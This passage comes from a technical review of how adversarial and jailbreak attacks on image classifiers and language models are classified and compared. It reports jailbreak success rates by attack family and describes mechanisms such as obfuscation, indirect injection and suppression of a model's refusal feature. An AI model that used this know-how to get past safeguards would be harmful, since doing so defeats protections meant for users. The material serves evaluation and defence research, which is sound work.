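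Defences could reverse the ranking of attacks. On MNIST under ℓ2, the ten best attacks on the ordinary model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the defended one, worse than the median of about 288 expected from ten attacks drawn at random. The loss function may be one cause. On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy beat the difference of logits ratio in about half of the comparisons on the ordinary model and in 96% on the defended one. The team suggests that cross-entropy benefits because the defended model was also trained with it.

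The norm is partly a feature of the optimisation method. In this scheme, it shapes each step of the search, while the tester measures the finished perturbation separately. Under ℓ2 threat models, attacks that took ℓ∞ steps did better than attacks that took ℓ2 steps in 21 of 42 comparisons, so an attack's own norm doesn't determine which type of perturbation it is good at finding.

The total of 576 is a poor measure of diversity, because a fifth optimiser would add 144 attacks without adding a type. All the combinations also follow a gradient or something derived from it, so a defence that hides its gradient could mislead a large share of them at once. Sheatsley and colleagues compared accuracy curves, not the inputs each attack broke, so their results don't show how many of the 568 new attacks succeed on inputs where the original eight fail.

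### How a search misses an input that exists

A different optimiser can still add information when the earlier search failed because of a problem specific to that search. Pintor and colleagues group these problems into six types of failure and give an automatic warning sign, or indicator, for each.

| Failure | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | Part of the model has no usable gradient |
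| Stochastic gradients | Randomness or noise makes the gradient misleading |
| Implementation errors | The code throws away a successful input found earlier in the run |
| Non-converging attack | The search stops too early or takes steps of the wrong size |
| Non-adaptive attack | The search runs on a stand-in that leaves out part of the defence |
| Unreachable misclassification | The search gets stuck in a region where no direction looks better |

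To compute the indicator for the last failure, the tester removes the perturbation limit and runs the attack again. Without a limit, the attack could in principle turn the picture into any other picture, including one the model labels differently. A successful input must therefore exist, so if the attack still finds none, the search is at fault.

The team then ran APGD with two losses on defences whose original evaluations had known flaws, using 100 inputs per defence. Perturbation limits and most of the search stayed the same, so the columns differ in method but not type. The last column gives each defence's robust accuracy after the team repaired the attack for that defence.

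| Defence | Cross-entropy | Difference of logits ratio | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial inputs | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Neither loss is better in general. On defensive distillation, cross-entropy has the vanishing gradient that Croce and Hein described, which the other loss avoids by working from the raw scores. On deep neural rejection, which adds an output for suspicious inputs, cross-entropy works better because the raw scores become almost equal and the other loss divides by a difference between them that is close to zero. A tester who used only one of the two losses would have badly misjudged at least one of these defences.

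By contrast, two attacks that fail for the same reason add little to each other, even if their formulas look different. With random input transformations, both losses left the same 12% because neither attack accounted for the model's randomness. Averaging the gradient over many random draws reduced that figure to zero.

Some of these failures result from how the attack was run rather than from the model or the type of attack. One defence, based on making several networks disagree, had a robust accuracy of 48% after ten steps of PGD and 0% after a hundred. A paper comparing a new optimiser with ten-step PGD could have claimed an improvement of 48 points, even though PGD could have achieved the same result with more steps. Checking the indicators on the old attack first would prevent such a claim.

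The indicators can reveal a poor test, but a test that triggers none of them may still be poor. Pintor and colleagues compare this to software testing, which finds known bugs without proving that none remain. They also checked six published defences that had no record of a flawed evaluation. For each defence, APGD without a perturbation limit failed on at least two of ten sampled images, so better searches might lower these defences' results too.

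### Search and carrier in jailbreaks

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make the same separation for language models in *Jailbreak Foundry*, a system that uses language-model agents to turn papers on jailbreaks into working code. They reproduced 30 attacks and gave each one two labels. The search label describes how the attack generates and chooses its prompts, and the carrier label describes how the prompt disguises the request. Counting their labels gives this table.

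| Search | Rewording | Invented context | Formal structure | Obfuscation | Several carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no search | 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Random variants | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Adapts without the model's replies | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Adapts to the model's replies | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The attacks fill 12 of the 20 cells. Invented contexts occur with all four kinds of search, and attacks without a search use four of the five carriers, so neither label determines the other.

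Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and the same judge. Averaged over the models, attacks that adapt to the model's replies had the highest success rate of the four search families, at 60.3%. Formal structure, such as code or equations, was the most successful carrier, at 66.0%. The ranking varied by model. On GPT-4, attacks that adapt to replies averaged 71.5% and random variants averaged 45.0%. On GPT-5.1, adaptive attacks averaged 26.8% and random variants averaged 50.9%.

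These averages do not isolate the effect of search or carrier. Five of the six attacks that adapt to replies also use an invented context, and all three attacks with a formal structure use no search. The attacks also ran with the settings from their own papers, so they did not all get the same number of attempts.

A few attacks can determine a family's average success rate. On GPT-5.1, the random-variant family averages 50.9%, compared with 26.8% for attacks that adapt to replies, but this apparent advantage comes entirely from one paper's jailbreak, JAIL-CON. Two of the family's five attacks are versions of JAIL-CON, and they succeeded on 94% and 90% of requests. The other three must therefore average about 23.5%, which is below the average for attacks that adapt to replies.

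Attacks in the same cell can also have very different success rates. Mousetrap and the stronger version of JAIL-CON both combine random variants with obfuscation, but on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, Mousetrap succeeded 82% of the time and the JAIL-CON version never succeeded. A tester who treated the cell as covered after running JAIL-CON would have missed one of the model's worst weaknesses.

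### Choosing attacks by mechanism

A classification can also serve as a rule for building a benchmark. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* sorts single-prompt jailbreaks by how they get past a model's safeguards. Its taxonomy has four families, divided into eight categories and then into 17 narrower mechanisms called leaves. Every attack goes to exactly one leaf, according to its dominant mechanism.

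Ideally, the benchmark would include at least one attack from every leaf, but version 1.0 only guarantees one from each of the eight categories. It contains 12 attacks, so at least five of the 17 leaves must be missing, and at least four categories must have only one attack each. The published results cover 11 attacks, because the automatic judge could not reliably assess one of them. MLCommons keeps the list of attacks secret to stop developers from training against the test, so outsiders cannot check the coverage.

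The taxonomy determines which categories the benchmark covers, but success rates still influence the choice within them. The team tried several settings of each attack on about 15 requests and three models, then kept the settings that succeeded most often. When an attack produced a faulty prompt, they replaced that prompt with one from another attack in the same category. This assumes attacks in a category are roughly interchangeable. Mousetrap and JAIL-CON, which share a cell in a different taxonomy, show that this kind of assumption can be risky.

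One strength of the rule is that it doesn't count an old jailbreak used on a new topic as a new mechanism. MLCommons classifies the requested harm, such as violent crime or invasion of privacy, separately from the attack's mechanism, and it applies the attacks across 11 kinds of harm.

### An audit of 932 papers

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt so far to map the field. The team used a language model to search 932 papers on language model security and extract every named attack that targets models already in use. It found 6,366 mentions, which the team reduced to 2,521 distinct groups by merging spelling variants and aliases, partly by hand.

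Counting names overstates the number of distinct attacks. GCG appeared under 29 names in 376 papers, and AutoDAN, another well-known jailbreak, had 11 names. Counting by name would therefore treat these two attacks as 40.

The audit also estimates how often papers introduce new attacks. Of all mentions, 18.4% described an attack that the paper presented as its own. Iyer and colleagues call this an apparent rate, partly because a manual check found that their software had missed about one attack in ten, all of them lesser-known. The choice of denominator affects the rate even more. After checking, 1,133 of the 2,521 groups (45%) kept the label "novel". The rate per mention is much lower because papers keep citing the same famous attacks. It would fall further if they cited GCG more often, even if researchers invented new attacks at the same pace.

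The choice of denominator also affects one of the paper's conclusions. The audit separates attack types from methods of generating attacks, such as GCG and PAIR. New methods made up 11.0% of method mentions, while new types made up 24.5% of type mentions, and the team infers that work on methods has moved from discovery to refinement. But when each distinct group is counted once, roughly 55% of the methods were new, compared with 48% of the types. New methods make up a smaller share of mentions because papers cite methods more often, as baselines to beat.

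Neither rate measures how many attacks differ in kind. The team discarded 161 groups as irrelevant and sorted the rest into a taxonomy with 507 leaves, 401 of which contain an attack from the papers. Even if all 161 had been labelled "novel", 972 novel groups would remain for 401 leaves, so at least 571 of them were not the first in their leaf.

### Six of 24 cells

Iyer and colleagues then placed the 507 leaves in a grid of four targets by six techniques. Each technique corresponds to the layer of defence it gets past. They classify each method by its output, so GCG counts as obfuscation because it produces strings that get past input filters. The table gives the number of leaves in each cell and marks the cells covered by any of six public benchmarks.

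| Target | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images and audio | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78 (tested) | 108 (tested) | 125 (tested) | 53 (tested) | 0 | 13 |
| Control of tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (tested) | 0 |
| Private information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (tested) | 13 |
| Disruption of the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Indirect injection means hiding instructions in material the model reads from elsewhere, such as a web page. The benchmarks cover at most six of the 24 cells, or 25%, and only four if we exclude two that contain few tests. But the covered cells hold about 80% of the leaves, so coverage looks narrow or broad depending on whether we count cells or leaves. The team prefers to count cells because the cells with the most leaves show where researchers have worked, not where the danger is greatest. That is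 a fair objection to counting leaves, but counting cells gives a technique with one known attack the same weight as one with 125.

Where items fall in the grid depends heavily on the placement rules. The cell for indirect injection that extracts private information has two benchmarks but no leaves. The team placed the benchmarks by reading what their tests do, and placed the leaves by a different procedure. The paper also says that its three main benchmarks have no cells in common, but InjecAgent and AgentDojo occupy the same two cells in its tables. Only HarmBench, which tests jailbreaks, shares no cells with the other two.

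To check the sorting, two experts independently classified 115 attacks. They chose the same cell for 86.1% and the same leaf for 70.4%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.84 for cells and 0.70 for leaves. Agreement between two language models on 200 attacks was also lower for finer categories, falling from 94.5% for the four targets to 80.5% for cells and 63.0% for leaves. The most common disagreement between the models' labels was whether an attack was persuasion or obfuscation.

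### What a filled cell measures

A filled cell shows only that somebody has tested an attack with that cell's label, so covering more cells does not necessarily mean breaking more inputs. Suppose that A and B in the ten-input example belong to different cells and that C shares a cell with A. Testing A and B would cover two cells and break seven inputs, while testing A and C would cover one cell and break nine.

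Attacks from different cells of a taxonomy can expose the same failures. PAIR relies on persuasion and bijection learning relies on an encoding, so a taxonomy would count them as separate coverage. But in the Mistral-7B tests that Maple, Kumar and Tapwal describe in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, the full set of bijection-learning settings broke every request, so PAIR could add no further successes. The two attacks may still exploit different weaknesses. Neither their taxonomy labels nor results in which one attack breaks every request can show whether they do, but tests on a better-defended model could reveal a difference.

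Finer categories can make a benchmark look more diverse without any new tests. The audit's largest leaf contains 126 attacks that alter images, and Iyer and colleagues suggest splitting it into four. A benchmark with two of those attacks might then cover two leaves instead of one. The number of covered cells would not change, which is one reason to report coverage at a coarse level. Another is that classifiers agree less as categories get finer, so the count depends more on who sorted the attacks.

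A tester could check whether attack categories reflect real weaknesses by comparing which inputs the attacks break. If they do, two attacks from the same category should break more of the same inputs than two attacks of similar strength from different categories. Jailbreak Foundry records the result for every request, so its data would allow this comparison for 30 attacks on ten models. The success rates that Fang and colleagues report for each attack and model can't show whether two attacks broke the same requests. For image classifiers, a tester could similarly check whether robustness to one attack fails to transfer to another.

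Classifications are most useful for finding failures that current tests can't detect. Iyer and colleagues cite an attack that made reasoning models produce up to 46 times as much text while answering correctly. All six benchmarks score only the content of replies, so they would record this attack as unsuccessful, and it would add an empty column to their outcome tables. In a classification, the empty row for service disruption shows that somebody needs to measure cost and delay as well.

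## Comparing perturbations and failures inside the model

A category describes an attack's intended mechanism, but a tester can also measure the attack's actual effects on the input and on the numbers inside the model. If two attacks have nearly the same effects, testing with one might be enough. Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2024) tested this idea on images in *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*. They wanted to know whether attacks that perturb images in similar ways form groups, so that a tester could run only one attack from each group.

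### Twelve attacks and twelve measures

The team ran 12 attacks on the first 100 CIFAR-10 pictures against two classifiers, ConvNet12 and ResNet50. The attacks had 222 settings in total, which gave 22,200 altered pictures per classifier. The team measured the change to each picture with the four norms and eight measures from research on image quality. Unlike the norms, some of the quality measures depend on where in the picture a change falls.

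They also recorded whether each picture fooled the classifier and whether two detectors flagged it. MagNet rebuilds a picture with a network trained on normal pictures and flags it if the rebuilt version differs too much. Feature Squeezing compares the classifier's output on the picture with its output on processed copies. Both detectors flagged about 2% of normal pictures.

The team counted two attacks as similar if three analyses agreed. In the first, a clustering program sorted the pictures into up to 12 groups by their measurements, and the team checked which attacks fell in the same groups. In the second, they trained a model on pictures from one attack to predict from the 12 numbers whether the attack succeeded, then tested it on pictures from a different attack. In the third, they did the same to predict the detectors' verdicts, and scored the predictions with a correlation that is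 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing.

### Which attacks grouped together

Only the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump clearly grouped together on both classifiers. Both attacks use only the classifier's output label. On ResNet50, at least 99.8% of each attack's pictures fell into the same cluster. On ConvNet12, both attacks' pictures were spread over the same three clusters in similar proportions.

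FGM, which takes a single step along the gradient, and BIM, which takes many steps, grouped together on ConvNet12 and partly on ResNet50. Elastic Net resembled Boundary and HopSkipJump on ConvNet12, and ZOO resembled DeepFool there, but neither similarity held on ResNet50. The table shows how well a model trained on one attack predicted the detectors' decisions on another.

| Trained on | Tested on | ConvNet12 | ResNet50 |
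|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | HopSkipJump | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| HopSkipJump | Boundary | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| BIM | FGM | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| FGM | BIM | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| DeepFool | FGM | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| FGM | DeepFool | 0.17 | 0.62 |

Puccetti and colleagues call Boundary and HopSkipJump the most similar pair on both classifiers. On ResNet50, though, FGM and BIM predicted each other's detection better than Boundary and HopSkipJump did, and so did FGM and DeepFool. The evidence for even the similarity of Boundary and HopSkipJump therefore comes largely from the clustering.

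Because so few groups were stable, the team advised against reducing the set of attacks, warning that almost any reduction could compromise the test of a defence in unexpected ways.

### Could the settings explain the differences?

The attacks did not run at comparable strengths. FGM, BIM and PGD are close relatives, yet their limits on perturbation size were far apart.

| Attack | Range of limits (ε) | Success rate | Flagged by MagNet | Flagged by Feature Squeezing |
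|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | 0.001–0.01 | 70% | 5.7% | 4% |
| BIM | 0.001–0.1 | 88% | 63% | 65% |
| PGD | 0.01–10 | 100% | 99% | 100% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the published measurements suggest, the common limit of 8/255 is about 0.03. FGM's highest limit is a third of that, and a limit of 10 has no effect. Success and detection both rise with the limits, so the differences between these three attacks may mostly reflect perturbation size. The listed ranges may not be exact, because one FGM picture in the paper has a largest change of 0.03, which is outside FGM's range.

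The settings also made some comparisons meaningless. Almost all of PGD's pictures were detected, so a model trained on them can't learn what separates detected pictures from undetected ones. PGD's correlation of zero with other attacks is therefore no evidence that it differs from them, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that its scores are uninformative for this reason. Eight of the 12 attacks also succeeded at least 96% of the time, so a model that always predicted success would have almost always been right on those eight.

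Unequal settings can't explain all the differences in similarity between attacks. The similarities involving Elastic Net and ZOO changed with the classifier, even though the team used the same range of settings for both. The similarity between two attacks evidently depends on the model as well.

The advice against dropping attacks is still stronger than the evidence. The experiment shows that these 12 measurements don't provide a safe rule for choosing which attacks to drop. But the team didn't compare which pictures each attack broke, so we can't conclude that every attack adds something. Melis and colleagues made that comparison for AutoAttack and found that, on three models, they could drop two of its four attacks with almost no loss. A fairer version of the grouping experiment would run all the attacks at the same perturbation size and compare the broken and undetected pictures directly.

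The data do show why an attack's success rate is a poor guide for testing a detector. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack succeeded 99% of the time, and the two detectors flagged 73% and 78% of its pictures. DeepFool succeeded 97% of the time, but the detectors flagged only 3% and 4% of its pictures. Perturbation size may also explain this difference, but a developer who tested the detectors only on Carlini and Wagner's attack would have greatly overestimated them.

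### Recognising the algorithm behind a perturbation

A neural network can find differences that twelve summary numbers may not capture. In *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021) trained a network to identify which attack, if any, had been used on an image. The six possible answers were PGD, DeepFool, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack, a patch attack, and no attack. The team used several settings for most attacks and targeted four classifiers, so the network could not rely on traces of a single setup.

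| What the network received | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Altered picture only | 57.5% | 59.4% |
| Altered picture and true perturbation | 94.2% | 95.7% |
| Altered picture and estimated perturbation | 94.2% | 85.5% |

In practice, a defender doesn't have the original picture and has to estimate the perturbation. The team trained another network to reconstruct the original, then subtracted the reconstruction from the altered picture.

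An attack can have a recognisable signature without exploiting a different weakness. Suppose someone changes PGD so that it also darkens one corner pixel by a single brightness step. A classifier trained to tell attacks apart could recognise the new version every time, but the attack would still fool the model on the same images for the same reason.

Real signatures also carry information about more than the algorithm. Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, treated each combination of algorithm and parameters as a separate class and identified the correct class 85.05% of the time. Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, estimated the attack parameters used to make a picture. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021) found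 that, for each attack it tested, a classifier could identify the model the attacker used to make the picture. Changing PGD's step size or target can therefore leave a recognisable trace, even though few people would call the result a different attack.

More recent systems use signatures for defence. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, uses a classifier to identify which of eight attacks altered a traffic record. The classifier must choose one of the eight, so it would mislabel any new attack. All the altered records came from the same configuration and target model, so its accuracy could partly reflect those settings. *ReLATE+* (2025), a system for time-series data, only sorts attacks into two broad groups. It puts DeepFool, Boundary and Elastic Net together, although Puccetti and colleagues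 found no stable group of these three.

Attacks with different signatures can also share a trace that a detector can learn. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a detector trained only on images from FGSM, a one-step gradient attack, detected other gradient-based attacks with an average accuracy of 99.8%. The other attacks were largely redundant for testing that detector, whether or not a classifier could tell them apart.

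Souri and colleagues also compared attacks inside the classifier, by estimating how much each of its parameters contributes to an error. They found that different attacks affected different parts of the network, even on average over thousands of pictures. They concluded that researchers should compare new attacks by these effects as well as by success rate. But they ran PGD at three fixed perturbation limits and DeepFool with no limit, so perturbation size may explain some of the difference here as well.

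### The direction in which a jailbreak moves the model

Prompts have no common measure of perturbation size, so researchers often compare jailbreaks by their effects inside the model. For every token (a word or piece of a word), each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called an activation. We can treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Rewriting a request as a jailbreak moves the point, and cosine similarity compares the directions of two such moves. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

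Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared jailbreaks in this way on seven open-weight models, using 26 jailbreak types and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked on a model, they calculated a jailbreak vector by taking the activation at the end of the jailbreak prompt, subtracting the activation at the end of the plain request, and averaging the difference over 282 requests. On the four models easiest to jailbreak, the average similarity between vectors ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. Vectors for happiness and for an unsuccessful translation into Italian were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors, so the similarity isn't just a property of all activations in these models.

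The team then took jailbreak prompts that had already succeeded and subtracted a jailbreak vector, usually one for another type of jailbreak, while the model processed the prompt and wrote its reply. If two jailbreaks work in similar ways, undoing the shift that one causes should also stop the other.

They repeated this after removing the part of each vector that lay along the harmfulness direction, which is the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. As a control, they also subtracted random vectors. The table shows how often the jailbreaks still succeeded.

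| Model | Jailbreak vector | Vector without harmfulness part | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 35.4% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1% | 35.4% | 57.2% |

A vector from one jailbreak stopped most of the others. Even the vector from GCG, which adds nonsensical strings, worked on jailbreaks written in ordinary language. On six of the seven models, removing the harmfulness part of the vectors eliminated much of the effect, which suggests that these jailbreaks make a request look less harmful to the model. What remained of the vectors still did better than random vectors, so the jailbreaks seem to share something else. The Llama results are less certain because they come from only two or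 three jailbreak types and at most 50 prompts per model.

Removing the harmfulness component from the vectors barely reduced their similarity but greatly weakened their ability to stop jailbreaks, so most of their similarity did not come from what made them effective. How strongly the models appeared to represent requests as harmful didn't predict jailbreak success rates either. Jailbreaks that ask for a poem were among those that weakened this representation most, but they succeeded on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B.

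The intervention may also have worked because subtracting a jailbreak vector makes a model more likely to refuse in general, which would stop jailbreaks whatever their mechanism. On Qwen, where the intervention worked best, it also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by up to 16 percentage points. The comparison with random vectors rules out simple noise, but not a general increase in refusals.

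### Restoring the refusal feature

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) used an intervention that avoids part of this problem. They studied four attacks (GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of human-written prompts) on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. Their refusal feature is also the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests. All four attacks moved activations against this feature much more than chance would predict.

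To test whether that movement mattered, the team reset the feature during successful jailbreaks to its average value on the original harmful requests and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The attacks then almost stopped working, with no observed loss in the quality of the models' text. This test restores a single feature to a normal value, whereas Ball and colleagues subtracted a whole vector of a fixed length.

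Suppose, as a simplified example, that an activation has only two numbers, the first of which is the refusal feature. A plain harmful request gives (6, 0). One jailbreak changes this to (2, 3) and another to (2, −3). The two changes, (−4, 3) and (−4, −3), have a cosine similarity of only 0.28. But if the model refuses whenever the first number is 6, restoring that number stops both jailbreaks. Both therefore depend on lowering the first number, even though they change the second in opposite directions. The test doesn't show how each prompt lowered the first number.

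Yu and colleagues also trained models to refuse harmful requests while the refusal feature was missing, so that the models would learn to rely on other signals. They call this method ReFAT. The table compares attack success rates after ReFAT with those after ordinary refusal training on the same data.

| Attack | Llama, ordinary | Llama, ReFAT | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, ReFAT | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, ReFAT |
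|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 28.3% | 13.3% | 57.5% | 16.6% | 54.7% | 11.6% |
| PAIR | 29.1% | 11.5% | 43.4% | 21.8% | 29.5% | 8.8% |
| AutoDAN | 1.5% | 0.9% | 50.1% | 28.5% | 11.8% | 6.5% |
| Written by people | 7.2% | 5.5% | 15.3% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 9.9% |

One change in training, made without examples from any of the four attacks, weakened nearly all of them, which is good evidence that they depend on a common weakness. But the benefit was uneven, and AutoDAN still succeeded on more than a quarter of requests to Mistral. Some of the GCG prompts that still worked on Llama made it answer in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues computed the refusal feature from a narrower range of language, so these prompts may use another mechanism, or the same one in a form that the feature didn't capture.

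### Probes that fail on new jailbreaks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attacks and ran them on five open-weight models. They trained probes, small classifiers that use the model's activation at the end of a prompt to predict whether the jailbreak will succeed. On attacks from the training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

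The team then trained a new probe without one of the ten most successful attacks and tested it on that attack. They repeated this for each of the ten, with three kinds of probe. On four models, the average accuracy for each kind was between 41% and 64%. On the fifth, Ministral-8B, it was between 74% and 79%. Kirch and colleagues concluded that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt, though they accept that common features might exist in a form their probes can't detect.

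A lack of successful attacks could also explain at least some of the failures. The best attack on Llama 3.2 broke only 14% of the 300 requests, or about 42, while the best attack on Ministral, the model on which the probes transferred best, broke more than 90%. Safety training is another possible explanation, since Kirch and colleagues point out that Ministral had no special safety training.

The other explanation is a shift in the probe's scores. Suppose a probe predicts success for any score above 5. On familiar attacks, successful prompts score 7 and failed ones score 3. On a new attack, they score 4 and 1. The feature the probe learned still separates success from failure, but the probe now predicts that every prompt will fail. If the attack succeeds 60% of the time, the probe's accuracy is 40%, which is worse than guessing.

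Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to alter activations while the models answered 100 plain harmful requests. The most effective probe could raise the average compliance rate from 21% to 41% or lower it to about 5%, so the features it found do influence behaviour. But the requests contained no jailbreaks, so this test doesn't show that different jailbreaks act on different features.

The two sides also asked different questions. Ball and colleagues measured what changes when a plain request becomes a jailbreak, while Kirch and colleagues looked for what separates successful jailbreak prompts from failed ones. Even if all jailbreaks make a request look less harmful, each could still fail for its own reasons, such as using a cipher the model can't read.

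### Different early, similar late

*SoK*, a systematic review of jailbreaks and defences by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), offers a possible way to reconcile these results. They tested 13 attacks on ten models and plotted the activations of successful prompts at two depths in one unnamed model. At layer 5, the prompts clustered by attack. At layer 30, all the jailbreaks lay in a region apart from harmless prompts. Different attacks might therefore produce distinct activations in early layers but similar ones in later layers.

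The plots alone are weak evidence for this. Activations in early layers largely reflect a prompt's wording, so a cipher and a fictional scene would probably form separate clusters there even if both attacks failed. The plots also come from t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and can distort the distances between clusters. At layer 30, the important comparison would be between the jailbreaks and plain harmful requests that the model refused. If both lay in the same region, that region would indicate a harmful request rather than a successful attack.

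Xu and colleagues also propose a measure called depth of disruption, the distance at a given layer between the average activations of an attack's successful and failed prompts. For most attacks, this distance was largest in the final layers. The measure can show where in the model success and failure separate, but not that two attacks are alike, because two shifts of equal size can point in opposite directions.

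Their tests of defences provide more direct evidence. One defence, Hidden State Guard, reads the model's activations and blocks suspicious prompts before the model answers. On both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, it cut the success rates of 11 of the 13 attacks by at least 96%. The exceptions were ActorBreaker, which works over several turns of conversation, and MultiJail, which exploits weaknesses in how models handle different languages. The defence cut their success rates by 20% to 49%.

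These exceptions help show the limits of the shared mechanism. Some of the prompts that survived ReFAT also changed the language of the reply. Ball and colleagues excluded jailbreaks that use several turns or certain encodings, so the similar vectors they found come mainly from single-turn prompts in readable text. The case for a common mechanism is good for these attacks but much weaker for others.

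### What would show that two jailbreaks are redundant

High cosine similarity shows that two jailbreaks have a similar average effect on the model's activations, but part of that effect may be unrelated to their success. For example, jailbreak prompts tend to be longer and stranger than plain requests, and both properties could move activations in a common direction. Similarity is therefore most useful for choosing which pairs to test further.

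A probe that transfers from one jailbreak to another shows that the same information predicts success for both. This can make the second jailbreak redundant for testing a detector based on that probe. But transfer doesn't show that the information affects whether the model refuses. A failure to transfer is even harder to interpret, unless the tester has ruled out a shift in the probe's scores and a lack of successful jailbreak examples.

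An intervention can show that two jailbreaks depend on the same internal change, provided it restores a normal value and doesn't just make the model refuse everything. The jailbreaks can still cause that change by different routes. One might hide the request in a story while the other translates it. Training the model to recognize harmful requests inside stories would stop the first jailbreak but not the second, so a defender who fixes one route at a time would still need to test both.

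The most direct test is to train the model to resist one jailbreak and see whether the other still works, as testers already do with image distortions. The tester should repeat it in the other direction, because resistance to a broad attack may cover a narrow one but not vice versa. The answer can also change as the model improves. Before ReFAT, removing the refusal feature directly succeeded on 53% of requests to Llama, nearly twice the rate of GCG. Afterwards, it succeeded on 10%, while GCG succeeded on 13%, partly with prompts that changed the language of the reply.

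## Variety among prompts and new attacks built from old ones

Retraining a model to compare two jailbreaks takes a lot of compute, so many researchers compare the prompts themselves. Some want to know how varied a single attack's prompts are, and others whether a new attack contains anything that earlier ones lacked.

### Distance between prompts

An encoder is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two prompts is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so it is 0 if they point the same way. For n prompts with embeddings e₁ to eₙ, the mean pairwise cosine distance is

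diversity = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)),

where the sum runs over all pairs. Suppose three prompts have the embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The three distances are 0.2, 0.4 and 1, so the diversity is 1.6/3, or about 0.53.

*OpenRT* defines its diversity score by applying this formula to an attack's successful prompts. The table compares the score with the success rate on GPT-5.2 for 16 attacks.

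| Attack | Diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| EvoSynth | 0.820 | 99.0% |
| X-Teaming | 0.795 | 75.5% |
| PAIR | 0.787 | 38.5% |
| IDEATOR | 0.770 | 31.5% |
| Crescendo | 0.766 | 32.5% |
| CoA | 0.651 | 15.5% |
| HADES | 0.604 | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | 0.599 | 2.0% |
| GPTFuzzer | 0.528 | 11.0% |
| Mousetrap | 0.174 | 97.5% |
| CodeAttack | 0.108 | 22.0% |
| SeqAR | 0.087 | 25.0% |
| CipherChat | 0.055 | 14.5% |
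| JOOD | below 0.001 | 65.0% |
| CS-DJ | below 0.001 | 15.0% |
| Rainbow Teaming | below 0.001 | 0.5% |

More diverse attacks tended to succeed more often, but the rank correlation was only about 0.43. The four attacks with diversity scores between 0.5 and 0.7 succeeded on at most 15.5% of requests, while Mousetrap and JOOD succeeded far more often with much lower diversity scores. Diversity may not be why the top attacks succeeded, since most of them revise their prompts repeatedly or use several cooperating models, which could raise both diversity and success rates.

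Some of the scores are also hard to interpret. HADES had no successful prompts on GPT-5.2, and Rainbow Teaming's 0.5% is one success in 200 requests. The formula requires at least two successful prompts, so these two scores must include other prompts. JOOD and CS-DJ rely largely on altering images, and if the encoder received only the text, the score would not reflect variety in the images.

### Subject matter mistaken for strategy

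OpenRT's formula compares prompts written for different requests, so the score depends partly on how much the requests differ. To see how large this effect can be, suppose people ask about bread or bicycles, either in a plain question or in a story. In the simplified embeddings below, the first two numbers represent the subject and the last two represent the way of asking.

| Prompt | Embedding |
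|---|---|
| Plain question about bread | (3, 0, 1, 0) |
| Story about bread | (3, 0, 0, 1) |
| Plain question about bicycles | (0, 3, 1, 0) |
| Story about bicycles | (0, 3, 0, 1) |

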